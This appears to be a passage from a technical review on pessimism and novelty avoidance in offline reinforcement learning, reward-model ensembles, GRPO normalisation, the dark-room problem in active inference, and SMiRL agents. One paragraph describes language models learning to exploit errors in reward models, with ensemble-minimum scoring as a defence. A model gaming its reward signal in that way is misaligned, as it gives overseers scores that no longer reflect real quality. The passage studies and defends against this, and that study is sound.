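Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* why ordinary Q-learning fails when an agent learns only from recorded data. The target uses the highest value estimate in the next state, which may belong to an action that never appears in the data. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, the data show this accurately for three of them, and the network's estimates for the other seven have an error with standard deviation 5. The highest estimate then averages about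 6.8, and the agent uses this overestimate to update the values of earlier states.

*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) compares results on D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Soft actor-critic, a common online method that already uses the lower of two critics, averaged 16.2 across 18 datasets and scored only 0.7 on the expert dataset for the hopper robot. A version that uses up to 500 critics averaged 84.4. The minimum of 500 independent estimates is about 3.0σ below the true value, compared with 0.56σ for two.

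*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pessimism as the reverse of the optimism bonus that helps online agents explore. The resulting policy avoids regions that the data covers poorly, even if their true value is high.

### Three ways to subtract

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of actions that the new policy favours and raise the values of actions that are common in the record. If the agent keeps a separate entry for each action, the result of one update is

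Q(s, a) = target − α [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

where π is the probability that the new policy takes the action, β is its share of the record, and α here sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the record contains one action 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, while the new policy would take each half the time. With α = 0.5, the rare action loses 2 points and the common one gains 0.22, so the policy's average value falls by 0.89.

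The conservative Q-learning formula contains no direct measure of uncertainty, as *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An action that makes up 10% of the record gets the same deduction whether it was tried 10 times or 10,000, and whether its rewards are steady or vary widely. The method therefore favours even a high-variance action, such as playing a lottery, if the people who produced the record chose it most of the time.

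Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead train a model of the environment, let the agent practise in it, and reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

reward used for learning = r − λu(s, a)

Here u is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is at least as large as the model's error, then for a suitable λ the agent's score in the penalised model never exceeds its expected score in the real environment. The penalty improved scores on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets.

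A penalised agent can still enter uncertain states if the expected reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Yu and colleagues gave agents a record of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded them for making it jump. The agent with the penalty scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without it and 1,809 for the highest-scoring episode in the record.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead. It labels a state and action "known" if the model's error is guaranteed to be below a threshold. Any other state and action sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a penalty at every step forever. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to 100. More data shrinks the unknown region, and a noisy state can count as known if the model has learned the correct probabilities.

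### Agents that avoid novelty

The clearest examples of novelty-averse agents come from reversing an exploration method. Many online agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract this bonus instead of adding it, which they call anti-exploration.

Subtracting it from the recorded reward would do almost nothing, because everything in the record is familiar by definition. They therefore subtract it from the value of the next action:

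target = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

To measure the novelty b, they train a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions. The network reconstructs unfamiliar actions much less accurately than familiar ones, so its error indicates novelty. On twelve walking and running datasets, the agent averaged 50.3, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning and 25.0 for plain imitation. On twelve datasets for a simulated hand, the agent averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for conservative Q-learning and 36.7 for plain imitation.

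Nikulin and colleagues measure uncertainty differently, using random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights and gives an arbitrary output for every state and action. A second network learns to match those outputs on the recorded data, so a large mismatch indicates a new combination of state and action. Their agent averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets, compared with 16.2 for the same method without the penalty and 73.6 for conservative Q-learning. On six harder maze datasets, their agent averaged 76.6, compared with 0.0 without the penalty and 50.6 for conservative Q-learning.

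In another test, they removed the critic, so the actor had only the novelty penalty and a small incentive to vary its actions. With a suitable network design, the actor learned to copy the behaviour in the record.

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same state and action, so random rewards add nothing to the mismatch, and the penalty discourages novelty but not noise. It lowers the estimated value of opening an unfamiliar door, even one with a guaranteed payment behind it, but not the estimated value of playing a lottery that is well covered in the data.

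In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) added a novelty measure to encourage online agents to explore and subtracted the same measure to keep offline agents near their data.

### When the reward hardly matters

A preference for familiar states can determine behaviour even without a meaningful reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in offline records with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents with five methods. On many datasets, the agents still performed well, and some did better than agents trained on the true rewards. Simulated hopping robots trained by the more pessimistic methods stayed upright longer than those in the record, although they received no reward for doing so.

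Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Recording stops when a hopper falls, so the record contains little data about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that lead beyond the record, and therefore avoids falling. Suppose all rewards are zero and the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears in the record. The penalty is 0.1 for an action with 100 examples and 1 for an action with one example, so the agent chooses the action with more examples.

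The effect was weaker when the data contained many kinds of behaviour, because the agent then had many ways to stay within it. It largely disappeared for the half-cheetah, where agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The recorded half-cheetah runs all have the same length, so staying within the data doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

Engineers can use this tendency for safety. Li and colleagues deleted every harmful step from the records of a safety benchmark and trained agents on the rest with ordinary offline methods. The agents caused little harm except in tasks that involved moving in circles. But pessimism leads to quiet states only when the record consists mostly of quiet behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the record favours the wrong one.

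### Lack of data or noisy outcomes?

A penalty for inexperience fades as the data accumulate, while a penalty for noisy outcomes is permanent.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a penalty that grows with the variance of the outcomes and shrinks with the number of tries, like the standard error σ/√n. The table compares it with a penalty based only on the number of tries and one based only on the spread of outcomes. The steady option has an outcome standard deviation of 0.1, and the noisy one has 1.

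| Size of penalty | Steady option, 4 tries | Noisy option, 4 tries | Noisy option, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tries, 1/√n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Standard error, σ/√n | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Outcome spread, σ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

When an agent has equal experience of both options, the first penalty favours neither. The second favours the steady option at first, but the difference fades. The third creates a lasting bias toward predictability, even in an agent that knows both means exactly.

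MOPO's practical version belongs in the bottom row. It trains several models that each predict an average outcome and a spread around it, and uses the largest predicted spread as u. Yu and colleagues intended this to capture both kinds of uncertainty. Their theory, however, requires a penalty only for errors in the model, so an agent with a perfect model of a lottery should receive no penalty. The practical version still penalizes it for the lottery's spread. If that spread is 2 and λ is 1, the agent loses 2 points per play, however much data it has.

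Later descriptions don't always reflect this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that MOPO-style methods typically measure disagreement between models, a sign of too little data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) correctly describes the original measure as the maximum "aleatory" uncertainty, meaning randomness in the world. The difference matters because models can all predict the same odds for a coin flip, in which case they don't disagree even though the outcome is random.

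Some designers deliberately choose which kinds of uncertainty to penalise. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots and penalises only uncertainty from lack of data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) penalises both lack of data and outcome noise by optimising the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 10% is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. If outcome noise and lack of data each contribute a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is √2 and the deduction is 2.48. With unlimited data, only the noise remains and the deduction falls to 1.755.

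The gap between two critics' estimates can also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, depending on how the critics are trained. Fujimoto and colleagues train both critics on the same batches with the same targets. If the critics were tables, each update would multiply the gap between them by 1 − α, where α is the step size, whatever the reward was. With α = 0.1, only 0.5% of the gap would remain after 50 updates, so taking the lower estimate would deduct almost nothing for a lottery. Neural networks with different starting weights can keep giving different estimates, but mainly because they generalise differently.

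*Maxmin Q-Learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) trains each estimate on separate random batches, so noisy rewards make the estimates differ. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each estimate of a single-step reward fluctuates by about 0.23σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards. The lower of two independent estimates is then about 0.13σ too low on average, however long the agent trains, so the agent treats noise in the rewards as if it were a lack of knowledge.

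Scores on nearly deterministic benchmarks can't show which kind of uncertainty an agent avoids. A better test would have an offline agent choose between a safe option and a lottery with the same average result, given 10,000 recorded results for each. Across many runs, an agent that penalises a lack of data should choose the two about equally often, while one that penalises the predicted spread of results should nearly always choose the safe option.

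### When pessimism costs reward

Lan and colleagues tested when pessimism helps, using a version of Sutton and Barto's example in which the agent chooses between an exit worth 0 and a noisy state with eight actions. When the mean reward in the noisy state was −0.1, double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, found the best policy fastest. When it was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning was fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Overestimation drew the agent into the noisy state, which helped only when the mean reward there was positive.

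Their own method keeps N estimates of every action, takes the lowest estimate for each, and then chooses the action whose lowest estimate is highest. The minimum makes the agent pessimistic and the maximum makes it optimistic, so the net error depends on the number of estimates and the number of actions. If all actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −τ and +τ, their formula gives these average errors before discounting:

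| Number of estimates N | State with one action | State with eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.78τ |
| 2 | −0.33τ | +0.40τ |
| 4 | −0.60τ | −0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.78τ | −0.44τ |

An agent that takes the minimum of two value estimates underrates a noisy state with one action but still overrates a noisy state with eight. Taking the minimum therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer low-noise states. With four estimates, the downward bias from taking the minimum nearly cancels the upward bias from maximizing over the eight actions.

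Less optimism can also stop an agent recognising a better option in a world without randomness. In an example from Ren and colleagues, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 1.1 per step or move permanently to another that gives 1. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. The network's errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, small compared with the true gap of 10.

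Double Q-learning can nevertheless get stuck at an estimate of about 100.16 for the first state. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or about 100.26, and the target for moving is 100. The errors are large compared with this gap, so the agent picks the better action only 62% of the time. Those mistakes keep the estimate for the first state low, which keeps the gap small. Ren and colleagues show that clipped double Q-learning can get stuck in a similar way. Both states are perfectly predictable, so the example shows that underestimation can lead to worse choices, but not that it makes agents prefer low-variance states.

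Penalties can also keep an offline agent from learning good behaviour that its dataset contains. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies MOPO's penalty to choosing drug doses, notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset includes expert behaviour. On a hopper dataset that was half expert data, Yu and colleagues reported scores of 23.7 for MOPO, 56.0 for MOPO without the penalty, and 111.9 for plain imitation.

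### Restoring exploration

An online agent can learn from cautious value targets and still explore. Optimistic actor-critic, which Kamil Ciosek and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a low estimate to learn values and a high one to choose which actions to try. Suppose two critics value one action at 9 and 5, and another at 6.5 and 6.5. An agent that uses the lower estimates picks the second action, because 6.5 is more than 5. An agent that uses the higher ones picks the first and collects data that can reduce the critics' disagreement. This changes which states the agent visits during training, and it can change the final policy if the first action is better.

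Distributional critics predict the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. In principle, they can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the predicted spread measures outcome noise and disagreement between critics measures lack of knowledge. An agent could then explore where the critics disagree and ignore the noise.

Truncated quantile critics, a method from 2020, can also add a bias against noise. The method combines the returns predicted by several critics and discards the highest ones to prevent overestimation. Discarding the top 8% of a normal distribution lowers its average by 0.16 standard deviations. This happens even when every critic is exactly right, so a noisy option looks worse than a steady one with the same mean.

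### Pessimism and normalisation in language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, much as an offline agent exploits errors in its value estimates for untested actions. One defence is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differ.

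For example, four reward models might all give one answer a 6, and give another 9, 8, 7 and 4. The second answer has the higher average, 7. However, its score falls to 4 if the trainer uses the lowest rating, or to 5.25 if the trainer subtracts half the variance from the average. The first answer scores 6 under both rules, so both favour it. The language model therefore learns to give the kinds of answers that the reward models agree on. Neither rule penalises outcome noise as such, and both fail if all the reward models make the same mistake.

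Another common technique looks like a penalty for variance but works differently. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes a group of answers to the same question. The training algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability p, the division multiplies the question's influence by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Zichen Liu and colleagues criticised this in 2025 because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, and they removed the division from their own version.

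For a single question with such rewards, the division changes how fast the model learns but not which answer is best. When improving on one question makes the model worse at another, the division also changes which question takes priority. Neither effect leads the model toward lower-variance environments, because the model doesn't choose its training questions.

When rewards are graded, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which strategy the model learns. Suppose a safe strategy always scores 1, while a risky one scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 1. In a group with one answer of each kind, the safe answer wins nine times out of ten. The division makes every win count equally, whatever its margin, so the risky answer's advantage averages −0.8. Without the division, it averages 0. With four answers of each kind, the division still gives an average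 of −0.56, though this approaches 0 in very large groups.

The division favours the strategy that usually scores higher, whether or not its variance is lower. If the risky strategy scored 2 nine times out of ten and −8 otherwise, its mean would again be 1, but the division would favour it over the safe strategy. Training on mathematics and code often uses only rewards of 0 and 1. Two strategies with the same success rate then have the same variance, so this bias can't arise.

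## The dark-room problem in active inference

So far, agents have favoured quiet situations because of errors in their estimates or because a designer lowered those estimates. Other agents have an objective that itself seems to favour quiet. According to active inference, a neuroscience theory developed mainly by Karl Friston, organisms perceive and act to keep their surprise low. Engineers also build artificial agents on this principle. Hardly anything is less surprising than a dark, silent room, so critics ask why such an agent would ever leave one.

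### Surprise and free energy

In this theory surprise is a number, not a feeling. If a model gives an observation o the probability p(o), then

surprise = −ln p(o)

The unit of surprise is the nat. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.05 has a surprise of 3.0 nats.

An organism usually can't calculate p(o), because that would mean adding up every possible cause of what it observes. The theory therefore has it minimise free energy, which it can calculate and which is never lower than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the standard formula:

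F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the organism's belief about it, and p(s|o) is the belief Bayes' rule would give after the observation o. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they match.

Suppose an animal thinks there is a 50% chance that food is nearby, and then smells something. The smell has a probability of 0.8 if there is food and 0.2 if there isn't, so its overall probability is 0.5 and its surprise is 0.69. If the animal keeps its old belief, its free energy is 0.92. If it raises the probability of food to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires, the divergence disappears and the free energy falls to 0.69. Perception can't lower it further, so the animal would have to act to change what it observes.

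### A room without surprises

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that if the probabilities used to measure surprise are just the frequencies of sensations, an agent that minimizes surprise should find the least stimulating place it can and stay there, but real animals play and explore.

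Friston replies that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose a place produces observations with frequencies p(o), and a creature's model gives them probabilities m(o). Its average surprise there is

−Σ p(o) ln m(o) = entropy of p + KL[p ‖ m]

The entropy, −Σ p(o) ln p(o), measures how varied the observations are. A dark room makes the entropy zero but can make the divergence large. Suppose an animal expects darkness 5% of the time, food 80% and anything else 15%, and compares a dark room with a kitchen where it would find food 80% of the time and something else 20%:

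| Place | Entropy | Divergence from expectations | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Kitchen | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The dark room never changes, but this animal finds it five times as surprising as the kitchen, so it leaves. Friston and colleagues point out that cave animals expect darkness and stay. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, such expectations can be innate, like an aversion to dehydration, or learned from experience.

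The answer works only if something stops the animal's expectations from adapting to the room. An animal that came to expect exactly what each place offers would have no divergence in either. Its average surprise would be 0 in the dark room and 0.50 in the kitchen, so it would again prefer the dark room. Friston relies on natural selection to prevent this, since a creature adapted to dark rooms can exist only if it can survive in one.

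### Whether the answer explains too much

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides the dark-room problem into three problems. The negative problem, which Friston's reply addresses, is that minimising surprise seems to require minimising stimulation. The positive problem is that an agent seeking only what it expects should still lack much of the curiosity, play and opportunism of real animals. Sims quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether a person who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. The triviality problem is that a theory can escape the first two problems by assuming suitable expectations, but may then fit any behaviour.

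Thornton illustrates the triviality problem with four camera robots at a football match. All four see the same pink blob and minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. The first crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. The second does nothing, because it finds blobs unsurprising. The third dislikes plain colour and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Surprise minimisation alone does not predict which of these reactions a robot will have.

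Friston replies that in any environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and selection will favour it. Clark doubts this, because a wood supports many species that live in different ways. Friston also accepts that part of the theory is a deliberate tautology, like the statement that surviving creatures are fit. Sims defends the theory by noting that natural selection is similarly circular and still describes a real causal process. But biologists can measure which traits help an animal survive without first assuming the answer, and surprise minimisation needs a similar independent check on what a creature expects.

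In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) compare the theory to behaviourism, which explained all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without reward, B. F. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this explanation was either false or so flexible that it ruled nothing out. Sun and Firestone see the same problem in the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave. The same reasoning could explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stand still.

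The objection is strongest when someone infers the expectations from the behaviour they are meant to explain. If the expectations are fixed in advance, as in the kitchen example, the theory makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) makes the same point about organisms, whose behaviour should follow once a researcher has specified the body, habitat and initial expectations.

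### Beliefs that do the work of desires

Sun and Firestone, following the philosopher Colin Klein, point out that an animal in a dark room can easily predict its hunger, which gets steadily worse until the animal dies. Predicting this perfectly would not move the animal to find food. To leave the room for food, it has to expect *not* to be hungry, and keep expecting this as the evidence against it grows.

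A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can remove the prediction error by fetching water or by dropping the prediction. Dropping the prediction is usually easier, so why the person would fetch water is a puzzle. Perhaps some predictions can't be revised, but people on hunger strike seem to revise their predictions about eating.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that organisms make optimistic predictions and hold some of them with high precision, which is the weight given to a prediction or piece of evidence. Suppose an animal expects a blood sugar level of 5 and its body signals 3. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the signal, the combined belief is (9 × 5 + 1 × 3)/10 = 4.8. This belief is still far from the signal, and the animal can close the gap by eating. If the weights are reversed, the belief is 3.2, which leaves little error to act on. They therefore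 treat the difference between a goal and a belief as one of degree. For example, a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may study harder, or may learn from bad results to expect less.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it satisfies every bodily expectation, and argue that people would still want to leave. They also argue that a prediction is optimistic only if the person desires its outcome, so the reply reintroduces desires under another name. Pessimistic predictions also rarely fulfil themselves. A person who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash to prevent it, but the theory seems to imply that the prediction would push them to drink.

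Precision might solve the problem, since an agent could give its pessimistic predictions too little weight to drive action. But something has to determine which predictions get high precision, and choosing the weights to fit the behaviour would bring back the triviality problem. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) concludes that the existing solutions either don't fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain could perform.

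Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the assumption that an agent needs an accurate model of the world. Accuracy can be a handicap. For example, a thermostat with its prediction fixed at 20 degrees turns on the heating in a cold room. If it learned to predict the true temperature, it would have no error to correct and would leave the room cold. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), Baltieri and Buckley had already built a simulated agent that seeks light using a simple model with little resemblance to its surroundings. Under some settings, the agent behaved in ways they call pathological.

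This largely solves the problem for artificial agents, because a designer can deliberately build in the inaccurate expectation, which then acts as a reward function. It explains less about animals, where the question is how the useful inaccuracies arose and why learning doesn't remove them.

### Expected free energy

An agent that plans ahead can't calculate the free energy of observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference agents usually choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G, which is the sum of two terms in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024):

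G = ambiguity + risk

The ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be, on average, even if the agent knew the hidden state. The risk is KL[q(o) ‖ p_C(o)], the divergence between the distribution of observations the agent predicts under the plan, q(o), and the distribution it prefers, p_C(o). A plan with a completely certain result can therefore have a high risk if that result is far from what the agent prefers.

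An equivalent form shows why these agents can be curious:

G = average surprise relative to the preferences − information gain

Information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its belief about the hidden state. The two forms agree because the entropy of the predicted observations is the ambiguity plus the information gain. The risk is the average surprise minus that entropy, so the risk plus the ambiguity equals the average surprise minus the information gain.

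With the same preferences as before (dark 0.05, food 0.80, other 0.15), the scores for four places are:

| Place | Ambiguity | Risk | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Kitchen that always has food | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Kitchen with food 80% of the time, already in the cupboard or not | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kitchen with food 80% of the time, from a random dispenser | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

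The dark room scores ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and the agent leaves it for any of the kitchens. It prefers the uncertain cupboard to guaranteed food, because opening the cupboard reveals a hidden fact and the results match the preferred mixture of food and other things. The dispenser offers the same mixture, but the agent prefers guaranteed food to it because the dispenser's results are pure chance and reveal nothing hidden. This objective therefore ranks two equally variable places differently, depending on whether the agent can learn anything from the variation.

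*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* applies the same principle to a maze. In this 2024 study, one arm holds a $1,000 reward, another holds a punishment, and a third holds a cue that shows which arm has the reward. An agent that minimises risk and ambiguity visits the cue first and then always collects the reward.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, use information gain to answer the dark-room objection. An agent that wants low surprise over a long period should accept some surprise now to predict better later, so it explores. Sun and Firestone reply that this answer doesn't specify how long the period is, and that people also replay favourite songs, which teach them little. A terminally ill person who finally takes an exciting trip has almost no future in which to use better predictions.

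The mathematics is also disputed. Seth and colleagues argue that curiosity follows from the theory and doesn't have to be added. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that expected free energy is only one way to extend free energy into the future, and that a quantity it calls the free energy of the future is a more direct extension. This quantity doesn't reward information, so both uncertain kitchens would score 0.56, and the agent would prefer guaranteed food at 0.22.

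Designers can also keep only some of the terms. The method in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) gives the agent no preferences about observations. It rewards the agent for learning the rules of its environment and penalises it where the next state is random. The agent therefore has an incentive to seek places it doesn't understand yet and avoid noisy ones.

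### The two-option test

Whether this objective creates a bias toward predictability depends on how the designer turns rewards into preferences. In the earlier test, the safe option gives a reward of 0 and the risky option gives +1 or −1. If the preferred probability of each reward r is proportional to eʳ, the probabilities are 0.67 for +1, 0.24 for 0 and 0.09 for −1. An agent that knows the odds and has nothing to learn from the result then scores both options at 1.41, so it has no bias toward the safe one.

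Now suppose the preferences follow a bell curve with its peak at +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The surprise is then a constant plus half the squared distance from the peak. The second term is 0.5 for the safe option and either 0 or 2 for the risky one, which averages 1. The agent therefore always picks the safe option, although the two mean rewards are equal. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes active inference as favouring actions that reduce the variability of outcomes. For rewards, this is true with bell-curve preferences but not with the exponential ones.

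Like the bias from a variance penalty, the dark-room bias comes from the objective and not from estimation error, so different preferences would remove it but more data would not.

### Preferences learned from experience

In the examples so far, the designer fixed the preferences. Some active inference agents instead learn them by treating frequent observations as preferred ones. In *Active inference* (2019), simulated agents with no initial goals learned preferences this way, and the paper warns that these preferences may conflict with the environment's reward.

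Suppose an agent keeps counts for darkness, food and other things, starts each count at 1, and divides each count by the total to get its preferences. After 97 observations of darkness, its preferences are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The dark room now scores 0.02 and the kitchen with the uncertain cupboard scores 4.10. Lower scores are better, so the agent stays in the dark. Curiosity isn't enough to make it leave, because the kitchen's score already includes an information gain of 0.50, and with three kinds of observation a single look can't yield more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information.

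A single observation of darkness is enough to make the agent choose the dark room. With its initial, equal preferences, it scores the kitchen at 0.60 and the dark room at 1.10, and it would choose the kitchen because lower scores are better. After one dark observation, the kitchen scores 0.89 and the dark room 0.69. Every further dark observation strengthens the agent's choice of the dark room. SMiRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards agents for reaching familiar states, deliberately builds in a similar loop.

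Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tested such agents in simulated worlds. They trained a neural network to model each world, then froze it, so that any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. The agents received no reward. They started with equal preferences and updated them after each of 50 episodes, in runs with ten random seeds.

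One test environment was a frozen lake, a grid of 16 by 16 tiles. When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small section of it and became increasingly confident in their preference for it. Sajid and colleagues measured exploration by how far the path in one episode strayed from the paths in others. Exploration was highest when the map changed every 20 steps. When the map changed at every step, the agents again stopped exploring and went straight to one of two preferred locations.

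The second world was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, even though the floor pattern kept changing, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. This behaviour closely resembles the dark room. The comparison agents, which used expected free energy without learned preferences, didn't become attached to the walls.

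The results show that learned preferences can confine an agent, but they don't establish a preference for predictability. The unchanging lake was equally stable throughout, so the agents there were seeking the familiar. The preference for walls in the changing room fits a preference for predictability better, because the walls were the stable part. But Sajid and colleagues explain this behaviour partly by how fast the preference for walls built up, and an agent that often sees walls would come to prefer them even if they weren't stable. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing agents a stable area and a changing one equally often before letting them choose.

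Sajid and colleagues also report that agents kept exploring when the method removed some of their accumulated preferences. They warn against using the method where designers need to control behaviour, as in self-driving cars, because without a reward function designers have no clear way to tell the agent what to do.

### Where estimation error comes back in

If an agent learns its preferences from what it observes, errors in its value estimates can shape those preferences, because the estimates affect which options it chooses and therefore what it observes. Suppose the hot stove effect has driven such an agent from a variable option to a steady one. An agent that learned only values would just underestimate the variable option. This agent also comes to prefer the steady option's results because it keeps observing them, so an accident of sampling becomes part of its objective.

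Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, point out that an agent that learns while pursuing its goals sees a narrower range of situations. This makes learning easier, but it can also make the agent's model of the world converge too early. Information gain helps by sending the agent to situations its model doesn't cover, provided that its preferences aren't already too strong.

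Learned preferences are also harder to correct than a value estimate. The agent with 97 dark observations would learn from a few visits to the kitchen that there is usually food there, but someone would have to carry it there about 96 times before its preferences changed enough for it to choose the kitchen itself. To undo the effect, a designer therefore has to give the agent better data and also either reset its preferences or make old observations count for less.

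## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

An active inference agent that learns its preferences from experience can come to prefer whatever it sees most often. SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) makes this preference for the familiar the agent's entire reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) asked in *SMiRL* whether an agent driven to keep things orderly could learn useful skills without any reward for the task itself.

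In experiments with these agents, the designers put a preference for predictability into the reward. The experiments therefore show how such a preference changes behaviour, but not that estimation error produces it.

### How SMiRL works

The agent starts each episode (one run of the task) with an empty memory, and then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action and reaches a new state s.
2. It receives the reward log p(s). Here p is a density model, which is a probability distribution fitted to the states seen so far in the episode.
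3. It adds s to its memory and refits p.
4. Its policy chooses the next action from the new state, the parameters of p and the number of steps so far.

The reward is the negative of the surprise, so familiar states give more reward. For Tetris, the density model stores the share of frames in which each cell of the board was full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it full adds 2.30 nats of surprise and finding it empty adds 0.11. The agent sums the surprise over all the cells. For simulated robots, the model fits a bell curve to each sensor reading instead.

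The policy needs the parameters of p as input because the same state can be surprising early in an episode and familiar later. Without them, the reward for a state would seem to change for no reason. The parameters also let the agent learn that its current actions affect what will be familiar later.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon robot that builds a shelter from changing weather. Suppose the weather takes one of nine forms at random at every step, while the inside of the shelter always looks the same. The model starts with a count of 1 for each of these ten views. After ten steps outside, another look at the weather has an average surprise of 2.4, and a first look inside has a surprise of 3.0, so an agent that considered only the next step would stay outside. But the surprise inside falls to 2.0 by the third step there and 0.2 by the ninetieth. Total surprise over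 those 90 steps is about 48 inside, compared with 205 outside, so an agent that minimized the total would go in.

A SMiRL agent prefers predictable observations, not steady rewards. In the two-option test with screens, an agent that sees only the screens will choose the blank one, whatever the payoffs.

### Tetris, Doom and robots that might fall

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for observations that its networks predict badly. They also trained agents on each game's own reward. The Tetris and Doom results are averages over six random seeds.

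The Tetris board was 4 cells wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never let the pieces reach the top, matching the agent trained on the game's reward. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same. The curious agents built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell as training went on.

In two tasks from the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs at the agent. SMiRL learned to dodge them, while the curious agents again got worse with training.

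A simulated humanoid robot faced three tests, each run with 12 random seeds. It learned to brace itself against the ground when sliding toward a cliff, and to jump forward on a treadmill moving backward at one metre per second. On a narrow pedestal, it kept its balance while objects hit it. Robots rewarded for curiosity jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because falling in new ways produced new observations.

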